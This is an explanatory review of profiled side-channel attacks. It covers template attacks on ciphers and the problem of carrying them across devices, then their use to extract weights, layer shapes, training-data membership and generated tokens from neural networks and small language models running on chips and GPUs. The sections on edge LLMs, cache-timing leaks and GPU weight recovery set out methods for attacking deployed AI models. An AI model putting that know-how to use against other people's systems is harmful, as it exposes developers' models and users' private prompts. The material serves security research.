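# Profiled side-channel attacks as a model for extracting secrets from deployed AI models

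## Profiled attacks, deployed models and the secrets they hold

A side-channel attack recovers secret information from a by-product of computing, such as the electricity a chip draws, the radio waves it gives off or the time it takes to finish. The by-product is called a side channel, and it varies with what the system is computing. Cryptographers began publishing such attacks in the 1990s, mostly against smart cards, where the secret was a cipher key. In a profiled side-channel attack, the attacker first uses a device of the same type as the target, which they control and whose secret they know, to fit a statistical model of how the signal varies with the secret. They then apply that model to signals from the target to infer its secret.

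Since about 2018, researchers have used these techniques against neural networks. A company may run a model it paid to train inside customers' cameras and cars, or on its own servers for public use. Either way, the model holds information that outsiders want. How well the profiled attack describes this threat depends on whether practising on a system the attacker controls helps them extract the secret from one they don't.

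### The sound of typing

The keys of a keyboard make slightly different sounds, so a recording of someone typing carries information about the text. *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited* (Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar, 2005) describes an earlier experiment in which Asonov and Agrawal recorded 100 clicks of each key, labelled every click, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier identified about 80% of later keystrokes by the same person on the same keyboard. On another keyboard of the same model, it identified only around 25%, and the right key was among its top four guesses about 50% of the time.

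This is a small example of a profiled attack. The labelled clicks belong to the profiling stage and the later keystrokes belong to the attack stage. The drop from 80% to 25% is a failure of portability, which is how well a model fitted on one device works on another of the same type.

Zhuang and colleagues then used knowledge of English in place of labelled recordings. They took a ten-minute sound recording of a person typing English, grouped the keystrokes by similarity of sound, and used the regularities of its spelling and grammar to work out which group belonged to which key. They recovered up to 96% of the characters. Because the analysis used the victim's own keyboard, the attack did not have to carry over from one keyboard to another.

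Better classifiers have not solved the portability problem. Maurya's (2026) master's thesis, *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, used recordings from 53 people on 37 laptop keyboards. Four standard classifiers scored between 88% and 95% on keyboards in the training data, but only between 48% and 58% on unfamiliar ones. They had fitted the resonance of particular machines along with the sound of the keys. When Maurya trained a classifier to disregard which keyboard produced the sound, accuracy rose to 81% on unfamiliar keyboards, compared with 99% on familiar ones. Training on other keyboards therefore helps considerably here, but how much depends on whether the attacker accounts for differences between keyboards.

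### Profiled and unprofiled attacks on chips

A chip's equivalent of the sound recording is a trace, which records the signal during one run of a computation as a long list of measurements. Socha, Miškovský and Novotný (2022) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Non-Invasive Passive Side-Channel Analysis* that a power trace depends on the data because, in ordinary chip circuits, a burst of current flows when a bit changes from 0 to 1 or back. The current at a given instant therefore roughly follows the number of bits that differ between the old and new values, called their Hamming distance. If the old value was zero, this equals the number of ones in the new value, called its Hamming weight.

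An unprofiled attack takes such a formula as given. The attacker collects traces from the target while it processes known data. For each guess at a small part of the secret, the attacker uses the formula to make a prediction for every trace, then keeps the guess whose predictions best match the measurements. The method is called correlation power analysis when the match is measured by statistical correlation. Because the formula is generic, it is a tolerable approximation for many chips but is not exact for any of them.

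A profiled attack replaces the generic formula with measurements from a duplicate of the target. The attacker knows the duplicate's secret, records many traces, and models what traces look like for each possible value, including the noise. The 2002 attack that introduced the method used bell-shaped probability distributions for this. If the model is good enough, a single trace from the target can suffice, according to *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025), which also compares profiling the duplicate and attacking the target to training and testing in machine learning. Like other classifiers, the model can do very well on traces like those it was built from and badly on others. A profiled attack also requires a stronger attacker because, as Socha and colleagues point out, it needs an exact duplicate of the target, while an unprofiled attack does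 not.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of many small units of arithmetic called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, which are numbers set during training. It then adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

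Take a neuron with two inputs, weights 3 and 1, and a bias of −4. For the inputs 2 and 4:

- after the first multiplication the running total is 3 × 2 = 6;
- after the second it is 6 + 1 × 4 = 10;
- with the bias it is 10 − 4 = 6, and ReLU leaves the output at 6.

For the inputs 1 and 0 the total is 3 + 0 − 4 = −1, and the output is 0.

The running totals are called partial sums. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, write them as $z_{i+1} = w_i x_i + z_i$, starting from $z_0 = 0$, where $w_i$ is a weight and $x_i$ the input it multiplies. They are the natural target for anyone measuring the chip, because each one combines an input the attacker may know with a weight the attacker wants. *Kraken* (2026) compares this with a cipher, with the inputs as the known values, the weights as the key, and the partial sums as the intermediate values that depend on the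 key.

An attacker who knew the input was 2 and could read the first partial sum, 6, would divide to get the weight, 3. Power measurements reveal less. Suppose they reveal only how many ones the sum has in binary, and that the weight is a whole number from 0 to 7. The sum 6 is 110 in binary, which has two ones, but weights of 5 and 6 would give 10 and 12, or 1010 and 1100, which also have two ones each. A second run with the input 3 rules out the weight 5, because 15 has four ones and the true product, 9, has two. It doesn't rule out the weight 6, because 18 also has two. No input to this one multiplication can distinguish 3 from 6, because the weight 6 always gives double the product, and doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing the number of ones.

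*SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), describes the same difficulty in real networks, where several candidate weights can lead to the same predicted power draw because the operations are linear. Ciphers use strongly nonlinear steps, which make it much faster to tell wrong guesses from the right one.

Neurons side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The number of layers, their types and their sizes make up the architecture. When the network chooses between options, its last layer produces logits, one raw score for each option, and a standard formula turns these into probabilities. With two options, logits of 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 73% and 27%.

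A language model's options are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) studies the small model LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose last layer turns 2,048 numbers into 128,256 logits. That layer alone has about 263 million weights. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next one.

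### The secrets

"Stealing a model" can mean several things, and some of the secrets around a model do not belong to its developer.

| Secret | What the attacker is after | Who loses by it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | The stored numbers themselves | The developer |
| Architecture | The number, types and sizes of the layers | The developer |
| Working imitation | Another model that gives similar answers | The developer |
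| Membership | Whether a particular record was in the training data | The person the record describes |
| Training text | The wording of documents used in training | Their authors, and people named in them |
| Users' prompts | What somebody asked the model | The user |

A cipher key with a few wrong bits is useless, so an attack on a cipher must recover the exact key. Qaiss and colleagues observe that an attacker who copies a model often doesn't need the exact weights and can settle for a copy that classifies about as accurately as the original, or one that serves as a stand-in while the attacker designs inputs to fool the original.

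Exactness may not even be available. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports a result by Jagielski and colleagues that nobody can extract a model exactly by querying it. The two-input neuron shows one reason. Double its weights and its bias, then halve the weight by which the next layer multiplies its output, and every answer the network gives stays the same. The answers cannot reveal which version the developer has. A chip, on the other hand, holds one particular version, and its power draw depends on that version. This is why physical measurement can aim at the exact weights when queries cannot. (A copy that agrees with the original on every input is a hard target as well: NIST describes the general problem as NP-hard, so there is no known method that is fast in all cases. In practice an imitation agrees on most inputs.)

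Attackers usually seek a model's architecture as a step towards extracting its weights. Every weight-extraction method that Horváth and colleagues surveyed either recovered the architecture first or assumed that the attacker knew it.

Revealing membership, meaning whether a particular record was in the training data, can do harm even though the answer is only a yes or no. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that someone's record is in the data reveals their diagnosis. No single weight stores the answer, so attackers infer it from how the model behaves, often after training their own models on records they know. Most published attacks use the model's responses, although *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses power traces. Attackers can recover the training text itself only where the model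 has memorised it closely enough to reproduce it.

Prompts differ from all of these because they are not part of the model. A weight stays the same between runs, so an attacker can average a million noisy traces to find it. A private prompt may be processed only once, in which case the attacker has at most one trace to work with.

### Three kinds of access

An attacker who holds the chip, or can get a probe close to it, observes its power use or radiation throughout the computation. According to Horváth and colleagues, such attacks generally assume that the attacker can get near a device without countermeasures, record traces, and profile an identical device. In the radiation of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, Alhalawani and colleagues could pick out the sixteen main blocks of the LLaMA model running one after another for a single token. They trained a classifier on traces of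 the model producing 50 sensitive words, most of them medical, and it identified the word in 97.2% of new traces. Their attack is meant to carry over from a reference device to a victim's device, but the new traces came from the same collection as the training traces. The 97.2% is therefore evidence that the profile fits, but little evidence that it would work on another device.

An attacker who can run an ordinary program on the same computer as the model needs no probe. Programs on one processor compete for its cache, a small store of recently used data that is faster than main memory. By timing its own memory accesses, a program can detect which parts of the cache another program has just used. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the step in which a language model's software looks up each token's number in a table to turn it into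 text. Different tokens use different parts of the table, and the researchers reconstructed the gist of the model's output from the pattern of cache use.

Their attacker also builds a profile, but does so on the victim's own running model, by sending it prompts through its local interface and recording which cache pattern goes with which reply. The profile therefore doesn't have to transfer from one device to another. However, it can become outdated. In one of the two widely used software libraries they examined, the table's layout in memory may change whenever the program restarts.

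The remaining possibility is to reach the model over a network. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and an attacker with only network access cannot measure the chip. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual interface as one that accepts inputs and returns outputs without revealing the model's architecture or weights. A customer can choose the inputs, read and time the outputs, and on some services also obtain probabilities or other scores. Someone watching another person's connection sees only encrypted packets, with their sizes and timing.

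Neither attacker can buy a duplicate of the target, as the attacker on a smart card could. They have to practice on a model they have trained, a publicly available model, or, when the attacker supplies the text, the hosted service itself. Whether the substitute resembles the target closely enough has to be judged case by case. An attack can also succeed for reasons unrelated to practice, as the cryptogram method did with typing. Crediting the profiling would require evidence that the attack does better with practice than without it, and that the attacker practiced on a different system from the one under attack.

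### Outputs and the word "leakage"

In cryptography, "leakage" has a fairly strict sense. Anyone can see a cipher's output, but a good cipher's output gives no practical help in finding the key, so any information that does help must come from somewhere else. A model's answers are its intended channel, and they must depend on the weights and training data to be useful. Zhao and colleagues accordingly reserve the term "side channel" for effects outside a model's intended inputs and outputs, and *Shape and Substance* (2026) makes the same distinction between querying a model and passively observing the hardware it runs on.

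By that standard, the packet sizes and response times of a hosted model are side channels. A chatbot that recites a page of its training data is not leaking through a side channel, and neither is a service whose customer trains an imitation on its answers. In those two cases, "leakage" has the wider sense of output that reveals more about the secret than the provider wanted. To defend against side-channel leakage, an engineer can shield a chip or smooth its power use without changing the chip's results, whereas a provider who wants a model's answers to reveal less has to change the answers, limit who may ask for them, or train a different model.

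## The 2002 template attack, and what happens when the device changes

In *Template Attacks* (2002), the IBM researchers Chari, Rao and Rohatgi set out to break a cipher that gives an attacker almost nothing to measure. Other attacks of the time averaged away noise, which requires many traces of the same key processing different data. This cipher doesn't provide enough such traces.

The target was RC4, a stream cipher, which turns a key into a long run of random-looking bytes and combines them with the message. It starts by shuffling a table of 256 bytes in a way that depends on the key. After the shuffle, the table keeps changing as the cipher produces its output, and nothing an attacker sends in can influence it. Correlation power analysis needs a fixed secret that meets many known inputs, and here there are no inputs. Only the shuffle is left to measure. A well-designed system runs it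 once per key, so the attacker gets one trace of it, or a few at best. (Wi-Fi devices of the period were an exception, because they repeated the shuffle with a key that was partly fixed and partly changing.)

A single power trace of the shuffle seemed insufficient to identify the key. When the researchers subtracted one trace from another, two runs with the same key differed more than two runs with different keys. Averages of five traces were still ambiguous, and clear differences appeared only in averages of several dozen. The key did affect the power draw, but noise hid the effect in any one trace.

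Chari and colleagues measured the noise instead of removing it. Noise on a chip is larger at some moments than at others, and errors at different moments tend to rise and fall together. A radio receiver can pick out a very weak signal if its designer knows the noise well enough, and they applied the same theory to power traces. To learn these noise patterns for every value of a key byte, an attacker has to run the cipher thousands of times with keys of their own choosing, so the attack needs a duplicate of the target that the attacker can program.

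### Building and using a template

The attacker works on one small piece of the secret at a time, such as a key byte, and records typically a thousand profiling traces for each value the piece can take. The traces for one value form a class. Most measurements in a trace are unrelated to the key byte, so the attacker keeps only those taken at the moments when the class averages differ most. The RC4 experiment had 42 such moments for each key byte.

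For each class $k$ the attacker then computes a mean vector $\mu_k$, which lists the average reading at each of these moments, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which describes the noise. The diagonal of the matrix holds the variance at each moment, and the other entries record how strongly the errors at two moments move together. The mean vector and the covariance matrix make up the template. If the noise follows a bell curve, the likelihood of seeing a new trace $x$ when the secret belongs to class $k$ is

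$$p(x \mid k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^N\,|\Sigma_k|}}\;\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(x-\mu_k)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of moments. The expression in the exponent measures how far the trace lies from the average of the class, in units of the noise. A deviation that the noise often produces costs little, and one that it rarely produces costs a lot.

In the attack stage, the attacker puts a trace from the target into this formula once for every class and picks the class with the highest likelihood. If several traces involve the same secret, and the noise in one is independent of the noise in the next, the likelihoods multiply. It is easier to add their logarithms:

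$$d(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid k)$$

When the cipher's input changes from trace to trace, each guess at the key predicts a class for every trace, and the attacker adds up the scores of the predicted classes. (Comparing two likelihoods in this way is a general statistical method, and some tests of whether a record was in a model's training data use it too.)

Suppose each trace is a single reading. Readings from class A average 5, readings from class B average 6, and both have a standard deviation of 2. The likelihoods are equal at 5.5, so the attacker assigns anything lower to A and anything higher to B. Because the noise is large compared with the gap between the averages, a single reading gives the wrong answer about 40% of the time. A reading of 5.8, for example, is only 1.08 times as likely under B as under A.

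The average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$, and the error falls to 0.6%. Adding log-likelihoods has the same effect here as averaging: 100 readings that average 5.8 favour B by about 1,800 to 1. Chari and colleagues give the general formula for two equally likely classes with the same noise,

$$P_{\text{error}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

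where erfc is a standard function for the tail of the bell curve and $\Delta$ is the distance between the two means in units of the noise. In the example $\Delta$ is 0.5 for one reading and 5 for the average of a hundred.

An attacker with one trace can't average over repetitions, but they can use correlations between the noise at different moments. Suppose each trace also has a second reading, again with a standard deviation of 2, whose average is the same for A and B. This reading can't distinguish A from B by itself. But if its noise has a correlation of 0.9 with the noise in the first reading, the attacker can use it to estimate most of that noise, and using both readings cuts the error rate from 40% to about 28%.

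The effect was much larger in the RC4 experiment. When the researchers treated the 42 moments as independent, they misread as many as 35% of the traces for keys that differed in only a few bits. They then chose ten values of the first key byte that this method had classified poorly, built full templates from 2,000 traces of each, and classified tens of thousands of traces. The right value came first 99.3% of the time on average and 98.1% for the hardest value.

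A real key byte has 256 possible values, and Chari and colleagues extrapolated to that case rather than measuring it. They assumed, pessimistically, that every value has 50 to 60 others close to it, and expected the top guess to be right about 95% of the time. The chance of at least one error grows with each byte, so at this rate an attacker has a better than even chance of recovering about eight bytes without a mistake.

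The attacker does better by keeping a short list of candidates for each byte. The shuffle mixes every key byte into the steps that follow, so a wrong guess at one byte makes the next part of the trace fit badly, and the attacker can then drop that guess. A good cipher spreads small differences in the key quickly, which helps the attacker here. In the researchers' test over two bytes, a candidate with the wrong first byte survived for only one trace in 16,000.

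### The strongest attack, if the template is right

Chari and colleagues call their method the strongest possible side-channel attack "in an information theoretic sense". The claim rests on the theorem that no rule makes fewer errors than picking the class with the highest likelihood, provided the attacker knows exactly how probable each trace is under each class and the classes are equally likely beforehand. Those probabilities already account for everything in the trace that bears on the secret.

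However, the attacker has only estimates of the probabilities, and the theorem holds for the attack only as far as those estimates are right. The 2002 paper limits the claim to noise that follows a bell curve. Hanley, O'Neill and colleagues add in *Empirical Evaluation of Multi-Device Profiling Side-Channel Attacks* that the attacker would also need an unlimited number of profiling traces. Even then, the estimates come from the attacker's device and describe the target only if the two devices behave alike.

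In the example with classes A and B, if the target chip's readings are all 0.5 higher than those of the chip the attacker profiled, readings from A average 5.5, which is exactly the attacker's threshold. Half of them fall above it, so the attacker misreads A half the time. More traces don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the same 5.5 average.

| Shift of the target's readings | A misread, 1 trace | A misread, 100 traces | B misread, 1 trace | B misread, 100 traces |
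|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.6% | 40% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 higher | 50% | 50% | 31% | almost never |
| 1 higher | 60% | 99.4% | 23% | almost never |

With a shift of 1, more traces make the attacker more confident in the wrong answer. A hundred readings from A average about 6, so the templates give odds of roughly 270,000 to 1 in favour of B, and the attacker can't tell from the calculation that it has gone wrong.

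A shift of 0.5 barely affects an attacker with a single reading, whose error over both classes together rises from 40.1% to 40.4%. With a hundred readings, the error rises from 0.6% to 25%. The important comparison is between the shift and the gap between the classes, and templates are meant to exploit gaps that are small compared with the noise. A difference between two chips that is too small to see in a single trace can therefore ruin the attack.

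### Other chips of the same model

A template that works across devices is very useful, because the attacker can build it once and use it on every device of that type. *Templates as Master Keys* (Agrawal, Rao and colleagues, 2005) compares a set of templates to a master key for a whole collection of cards. Yet for about a decade, few researchers tested a template on a different device from the one they built it on. *Template Attacks on Different Devices* (Choudary and Kuhn, 2014) counts the 2002 experiments among those that used the same device to build the template and to test it.

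Choudary and Kuhn built four boards around the same model of 8-bit microcontroller. They tried to read a single byte as the chip loaded it from memory, and they made the neighbouring instructions handle only zeros so that no other data would affect the trace. On each board they recorded 3,072 traces for each of the 256 possible values. They later repeated the whole recording on one board.

The templates worked very well within a single recording session, given enough traces. When templates from one board were used on another, the standard attack did much worse with most ways of condensing the traces. More surprisingly, when the researchers recorded the same board twice, templates from the first session did as badly on the second session as on other boards, or worse.

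The traces had kept their shape, and the byte values had mostly kept their order, but the overall level of the current had shifted. The largest shift was between the two sessions on the same board, which Choudary and Kuhn attributed mainly to temperature and other measurement conditions. This is the same kind of shift as in the two-class example, but here it occurred without a change of chip. A result from one device and one session is therefore a best case, because neither the device nor the measurement conditions change between profiling and attack.

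Subtracting the difference in level worked for one pair of boards, leaving less than one bit of uncertainty about the byte after 1,000 traces. For another pair it brought no real improvement, because the difference in level varied along the trace. A better remedy was to condense the trace with linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that combines the readings to separate the classes while giving little weight to noisy combinations. Each recording session took about two hours, so its noise already included some temperature drift, which the method could filter out. With the right settings, it left less than 1.5 bits of uncertainty, or fewer than three guesses on average, using templates from a single other board.

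Those four chips may have been a favorable case for the attacker. Choudary and Kuhn mention an earlier study by Renauld and colleagues of 20 chips with smaller transistors. Those chips varied much more from one to the next, and the template attack could fail completely on them.

The study by Hanley and colleagues also used 20 devices, all cheap smart cards with the same code. The cards ran the first steps of AES, a widely used cipher that encrypts data in blocks. The researchers recorded 10,000 traces on each card and fitted templates to 9,000 of them. They then used each card's templates to try to read one byte from a single trace, both on the same card and on the other 19.

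The error rate rose significantly on the other cards, but the increase varied widely. Whichever other card supplied the templates, seven cards were generally hard to read and another seven were mostly easy. An attacker who owns two cards and finds that a template made on one works on the other therefore has only limited evidence that it will work on a third.

Next, the researchers fitted templates to 9,000 traces drawn at random from 19 cards, and attacked the card they had left out. For most cards, this worked about as well as using templates built from the card itself, and only three still gave poor results. The number of traces was the same as before, so the improvement came from the variety of the cards. Templates built this way treat the differences between cards as another source of noise, and give less weight to readings that differ between cards.

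### Neural networks in place of bell curves

Gaussian templates also work poorly on long traces. A covariance matrix for 1,000 moments has about 500,000 separate entries, and the attacker has to estimate all of them from noisy data. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025) describes this problem and the restrictive assumptions of older statistical methods as limitations that deep learning overcomes.

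A neural network used as a profile takes a trace and outputs a probability for each class. The attacker trains it on labelled profiling traces, then sums its log probabilities over the target's traces, as with templates. The attacker doesn't have to assume a normal distribution or select the informative moments in the traces beforehand. Training raises the probability the network gives the correct class, and *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* cites a proof that, with enough data, this is equivalent to extracting as much information from the traces as the model can.

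Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also note in *Cross-Device Profiled Side-Channel Attack with Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that convolutional networks, which look for the same pattern at every position along the trace, tolerate traces that don't line up exactly. They add that networks can defeat some implementations protected by masking, a defence in which the chip combines its secret values with fresh random numbers.

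All of this makes the profile fit the attacker's own device better. Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Portability*, tested what it does for the attack on another one. They used four boards with the same model of chip running AES, and three different keys. The chip came from an old manufacturing process with large transistors, which they chose in order to keep the variation between copies low. They then counted how many traces the attacker needed before the right key byte came out on top:

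- with the same board and the same key in both stages, the best networks needed about three traces;
- changing only the key made no difference to them;
- changing only the board raised the number to seven or more;
- changing both raised it to somewhat more than 60.

A real attacker faces the last case, which took about 20 times as many traces as the case researchers usually report. An attack that needs 60 traces still takes little effort if the attacker can get them, but it is no use against something like the RC4 shuffle, which happens only once.

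The networks had overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training board that didn't hold for others. When both board and key changed, they were easily a hundred times as accurate on the training traces as on the target's. The usual safeguard is to set some traces aside and check the network against them during training. Bhasin and colleagues found that this check is misleading if the reserved traces come from the training board, because the network's accuracy on them keeps rising while its accuracy on another board hardly changes. They recommend training on equal numbers of traces from several boards. With two training boards, the attack on a third sometimes needed only two traces instead of more than 20, although the gain was small in one of their three tests.

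Bhasin and colleagues cite an earlier attack with the same weakness, on the encryption in a commercial wireless keyboard. The templates succeeded every time on the keyboard the attackers had profiled, but 28% of the time on another.

Cao and colleagues tested more pairs, using eight 8-bit microcontrollers of the same model, each with its own key. They trained a convolutional network on each chip. A network attacking its own chip needed between 12 and 17 traces. In 39 of the 56 pairs where a network trained on one chip attacked another, the attack had not succeeded after 500 traces. Some pairs were still nearly perfect. For example, a network trained on chip 3 needed only 12 traces for chip 2. Training on 20,000 traces from one chip worked no better on the other chips than training on 5,000, because the extra traces contained no information about the others.

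Changing devices did less harm on a different type of hardware. The researchers also attacked AES circuits on three boards with reprogrammable chips, where the signal was far weaker and the network needed about 1,000 traces even on the board it was trained on. Moving to another board typically doubled that number rather than making the attack fail, so the failure rate on microcontrollers doesn't apply to hardware in general.

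To reduce the loss, Cao and colleagues added a step between profiling and attack. They gave the network some traces from the target, without labels since the attacker doesn't know the secret, and retrained it so that its internal representation of these traces resembled that of the profiling traces. This makes the network rely on features that the two chips share. After this step, the attack succeeded within 85 traces on all 56 pairs of microcontrollers. Even counting the 100 additional target traces used for retraining, it did far better than before. The method also helped when the researchers measured radiation with a small probe, whose position changed slightly from one chip to the next.

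This correction needs about a hundred traces from the target before the attack begins, whereas a template attack was meant to work with only one. The attacker has to collect them only once per chip, because the adjusted network can be reused if the key changes later. But an attacker who can observe only a single run of a new chip can't use the correction.

### Two tests of one chip model

For *Adaptive template attack* (2025), Peng and Kuhn bought eight 32-bit microcontrollers of the same model from four distributors, to get chips from different production batches, and measured them all in the same socket on the same board. The chips ran Kyber, a method of agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. Its secret consists of several hundred whole numbers between −2 and 2, and Peng and Kuhn tried to read all of them from one trace.

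This test is severe because one wrong number counts as a failure. To succeed half the time against the version of Kyber that Peng and Kuhn attacked, the attacker must read each number with 99.91% accuracy. The same success rate on a 16-byte AES key requires only 95.76% accuracy per byte. A loss of accuracy too small to notice in one number can make it practically impossible to read them all correctly.

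Templates had a 100% success rate on the chip they were built on, for all eight chips. On a different chip, they succeeded less than 1% of the time in 35 of the 56 pairs. All 35 of those pairs combined chips from different distributors. In the eight pairs where both chips came from the same distributor, the success rate was above 84% in seven and 26.7% in the other. Pairs from the same distributor probably did better because chips bought together tend to come from the same batch. If so, an attacker needs a device that matches the target in more than its model number.

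Peng and Kuhn then adjusted the templates to fit each new chip. When plotted, traces from a new chip still fell into five distinct groups, one for each possible number, but the groups had drifted away from the positions recorded in the templates. An algorithm can shift and reshape the templates to fit the groups without knowing which number any trace belongs to, partly because Kyber's design fixes how often each number occurs. After this adjustment, 52 of the 56 pairs succeeded more than 97% of the time. The other four ranged from 2% to 80.2%, and three of those four had the same target chip. Like the retraining by Cao and colleagues, the adjustment requires a set of traces from the target, so the success rates for "a single trace" assume the attacker has already collected that set.

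Grootjen, Liu and Buhan reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *MIDSCAN*, using the same model of chip. They trained three neural networks on one board and attacked identical boards running AES. The two convolutional networks found the key byte with one trace on every board. A simpler network needed more traces, but only about 75 extra in the worst case. The researchers conclude that this chip needs no special measures against device differences, and suggest that these differences may be less of a problem on 32-bit chips than on the 8-bit chips used in most earlier studies.

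Peng and Kuhn also used 32-bit chips, so the number of bits can't explain the gap. Three differences in design probably explain more of it. First, all the boards tested by Grootjen and colleagues used the same key, and Bhasin and colleagues had found that a new board with a familiar key is far easier to attack than a new board with a new key. Second, the attack had to recover only one byte, while the attack on Kyber had to get hundreds of numbers right at once. Third, the boards were very similar, and their average power traces hardly differed. If they came from one batch, they would be comparable to the pairs from a single distributor, where the profiling also carried over well. On this reading the two studies agree, but an attacker can't count on conditions as favourable as those in the test by Grootjen and colleagues.

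Training on several devices avoids the need for extra traces from the target, but Wu, Won and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ablation Analysis for Multi-Device Deep Learning-Based Physical Side-Channel Analysis* that an attacker may have trouble getting those devices. In *s-MDM*, Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin (2026) therefore replaced the extra devices with artificial traces that imitate the variation between devices. Their method also uses no traces from the target. When the target was an electrically identical copy, training on real extra devices still worked better. When the target had a different circuit layout and measurement set-up, training on real devices gave unstable results, while training on the artificial traces worked consistently well. Real copies of one board cover only the ways in which such copies differ, so an attacker whose target differs in some other way has to anticipate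 how.

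## Weights and layer shapes measured from chips in the laboratory

In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) applied the 2002 template method almost unchanged to a neural network. They tried to recover all 32 bits of one weight, the first in the first layer. The network had seven inputs, three layers of five, four and three neurons, and 67 weights. It ran on a microcontroller, a small, slow processor of the kind used to control appliances.

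An attacker can't build a template for every value of a 32-bit weight, because there are about 4.3 billion of them. Fillo and colleagues instead built templates for the result of the first multiplication, grouped by Hamming weight into 33 classes. Because the attacker chooses the input, they can compute the product for each guess at the weight and find its class. They then add up the log-likelihoods over the traces, as in the 2002 template attack.

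For profiling, the researchers recorded 50,000 traces and gave the whole network new random weights after every hundred, making 500 sets of weights in all. The other 66 weights therefore varied along with the target, and their effect on the power draw became part of the noise in the templates. Templates built with those weights held fixed might have worked only for a network with the same fixed values.

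The researchers searched for weights between −2 and 2. That range contains about two billion 32-bit numbers, so scoring every candidate would still take too long. However, a guess close to the true weight gives products whose leading bits are mostly right, so the researchers first compared about 40,000 evenly spaced guesses on the leading bits alone. They then searched around the best guesses, using more and more bits.

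After seven traces, the true weight of 1.43 already scored higher than the 1,024 numbers closest to it. It was harder to rule out the weight divided by two, four or another power of two. A computer stores such a number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction, and halving the number changes only the exponent. In the earlier whole-number example, no input could distinguish a weight of 3 from a weight of 6. Here some inputs can, because the bits of the exponent also count towards the number of ones. Many inputs still don't help. For instance, when the true product lies between 0.5 and 1, halving the weight leaves the number of ones unchanged.

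The attack found the exact weight in 64% of trials with 38 traces, in 99% with 171, and in every trial with 263 or more. Each of the 100 trials drew its traces at random from the same 5,000, all recorded with the weight 1.43, so other weights might need more or fewer traces. When Fillo and colleagues used the traces in the order of recording, the attack kept returning 1/256 of the true weight until it had 446 traces. That may have been bad luck, or it may reflect slow changes in the measurement conditions. Random draws from the whole session would even out such changes, but a real attacker gets the traces in order.

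Several other conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the architecture and chose the input. Choosing the input helps most in the first layer, because the inputs to later layers depend on weights the attacker hasn't recovered yet. The program also multiplied in software, although the chip has a dedicated circuit for this, and the many small steps involved probably gave the attacker more moments to measure. Both sets of traces came from the same board, which the researchers reprogrammed in between, and they leave other boards and recording sessions to future work. Templates can do badly on a second chip, or even on the same chip on another day, so 171 traces is a best case.

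It is also unclear how much the templates contributed. Only 16 of the 33 classes had enough profiling traces for a direct estimate. The averages for those classes were almost linear in the number of ones, so Fillo and colleagues extended the line to estimate the other 17. But correlation power analysis assumes this linear relationship without any profiling. The templates also modeled the noise at five moments, which a plain correlation attack doesn't do, and the researchers used the profiling traces to find those moments. They report no correlation attack on the same traces, so their result shows that templates can recover a weight exactly, but not that an attacker needs them.

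### Why most attacks on weights use correlation

Researchers have been recovering weights without templates since 2019, when Batina and colleagues published *CSI NN*, the first well-known attack of this type. The attack measured radiation from microcontrollers and, according to the 2024 survey by Horváth and colleagues, recovered the number and sizes of the layers, the activation functions, and 32-bit weights to seven bits of precision. Every attack on weights in that survey compares traces with the predictions of a leakage formula, as correlation power analysis does.

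Unlike the attacker on RC4, someone who owns a security camera can record millions of runs with the same secret weights, so a precise model of the noise matters much less. Templates make more sense when the secret is the input picture, because it changes from run to run. Fillo and colleagues note that earlier template attacks on neural networks mainly targeted the input.

### Graphics processors

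A simple microcontroller does multiplications one at a time, but a graphics processor (GPU) does many at once, so an attacker's probe picks up radiation from all of them together. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from GPUs for the first time. They ran the first layers of EfficientNet, an image classifier, with random rather than trained weights on two small Nvidia computers designed for products such as cameras and drones.

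The attack includes a profiling stage, but it is more limited than that of a template attack. On a practice board with identical hardware, the attacker works out the order in which the program adds up its partial sums. The attacker then compares runs in which one weight stays fixed with runs in which it varies, to find the moments when that weight affects the radiation. The attacker doesn't model how any particular value appears in the radiation, and reads the target's weights using correlation with the generic formulas for Hamming weight or Hamming distance.

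The practice board therefore helps the attacker find where to look in a trace. Horvath and colleagues add that an attacker without one could find the right intermediate values by trying all the possibilities, which would take longer. This limited profile should also carry over between boards better than a template does, because the order of operations depends on the program, while the exact signal level depends on the individual chip and even on the temperature.

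On the older of the two computers, the attack recovered 9,564 weights and biases from the first two layers. Each was a 16-bit number. The hardest to recover needed up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to record. Most of the attacks in the 2024 survey had recovered only nine weights.

The attacker can reuse the same traces for every weight, so the main obstacle to recovering a whole model is computation. Recovering each 16-bit weight took about six minutes. At that rate, recovering 9,564 weights one at a time would take 40 days, and a million would take over 11 years. The attacker can divide the work among many machines. Horvath and colleagues couldn't recover a full model themselves, but they believe a well-funded company or state could.

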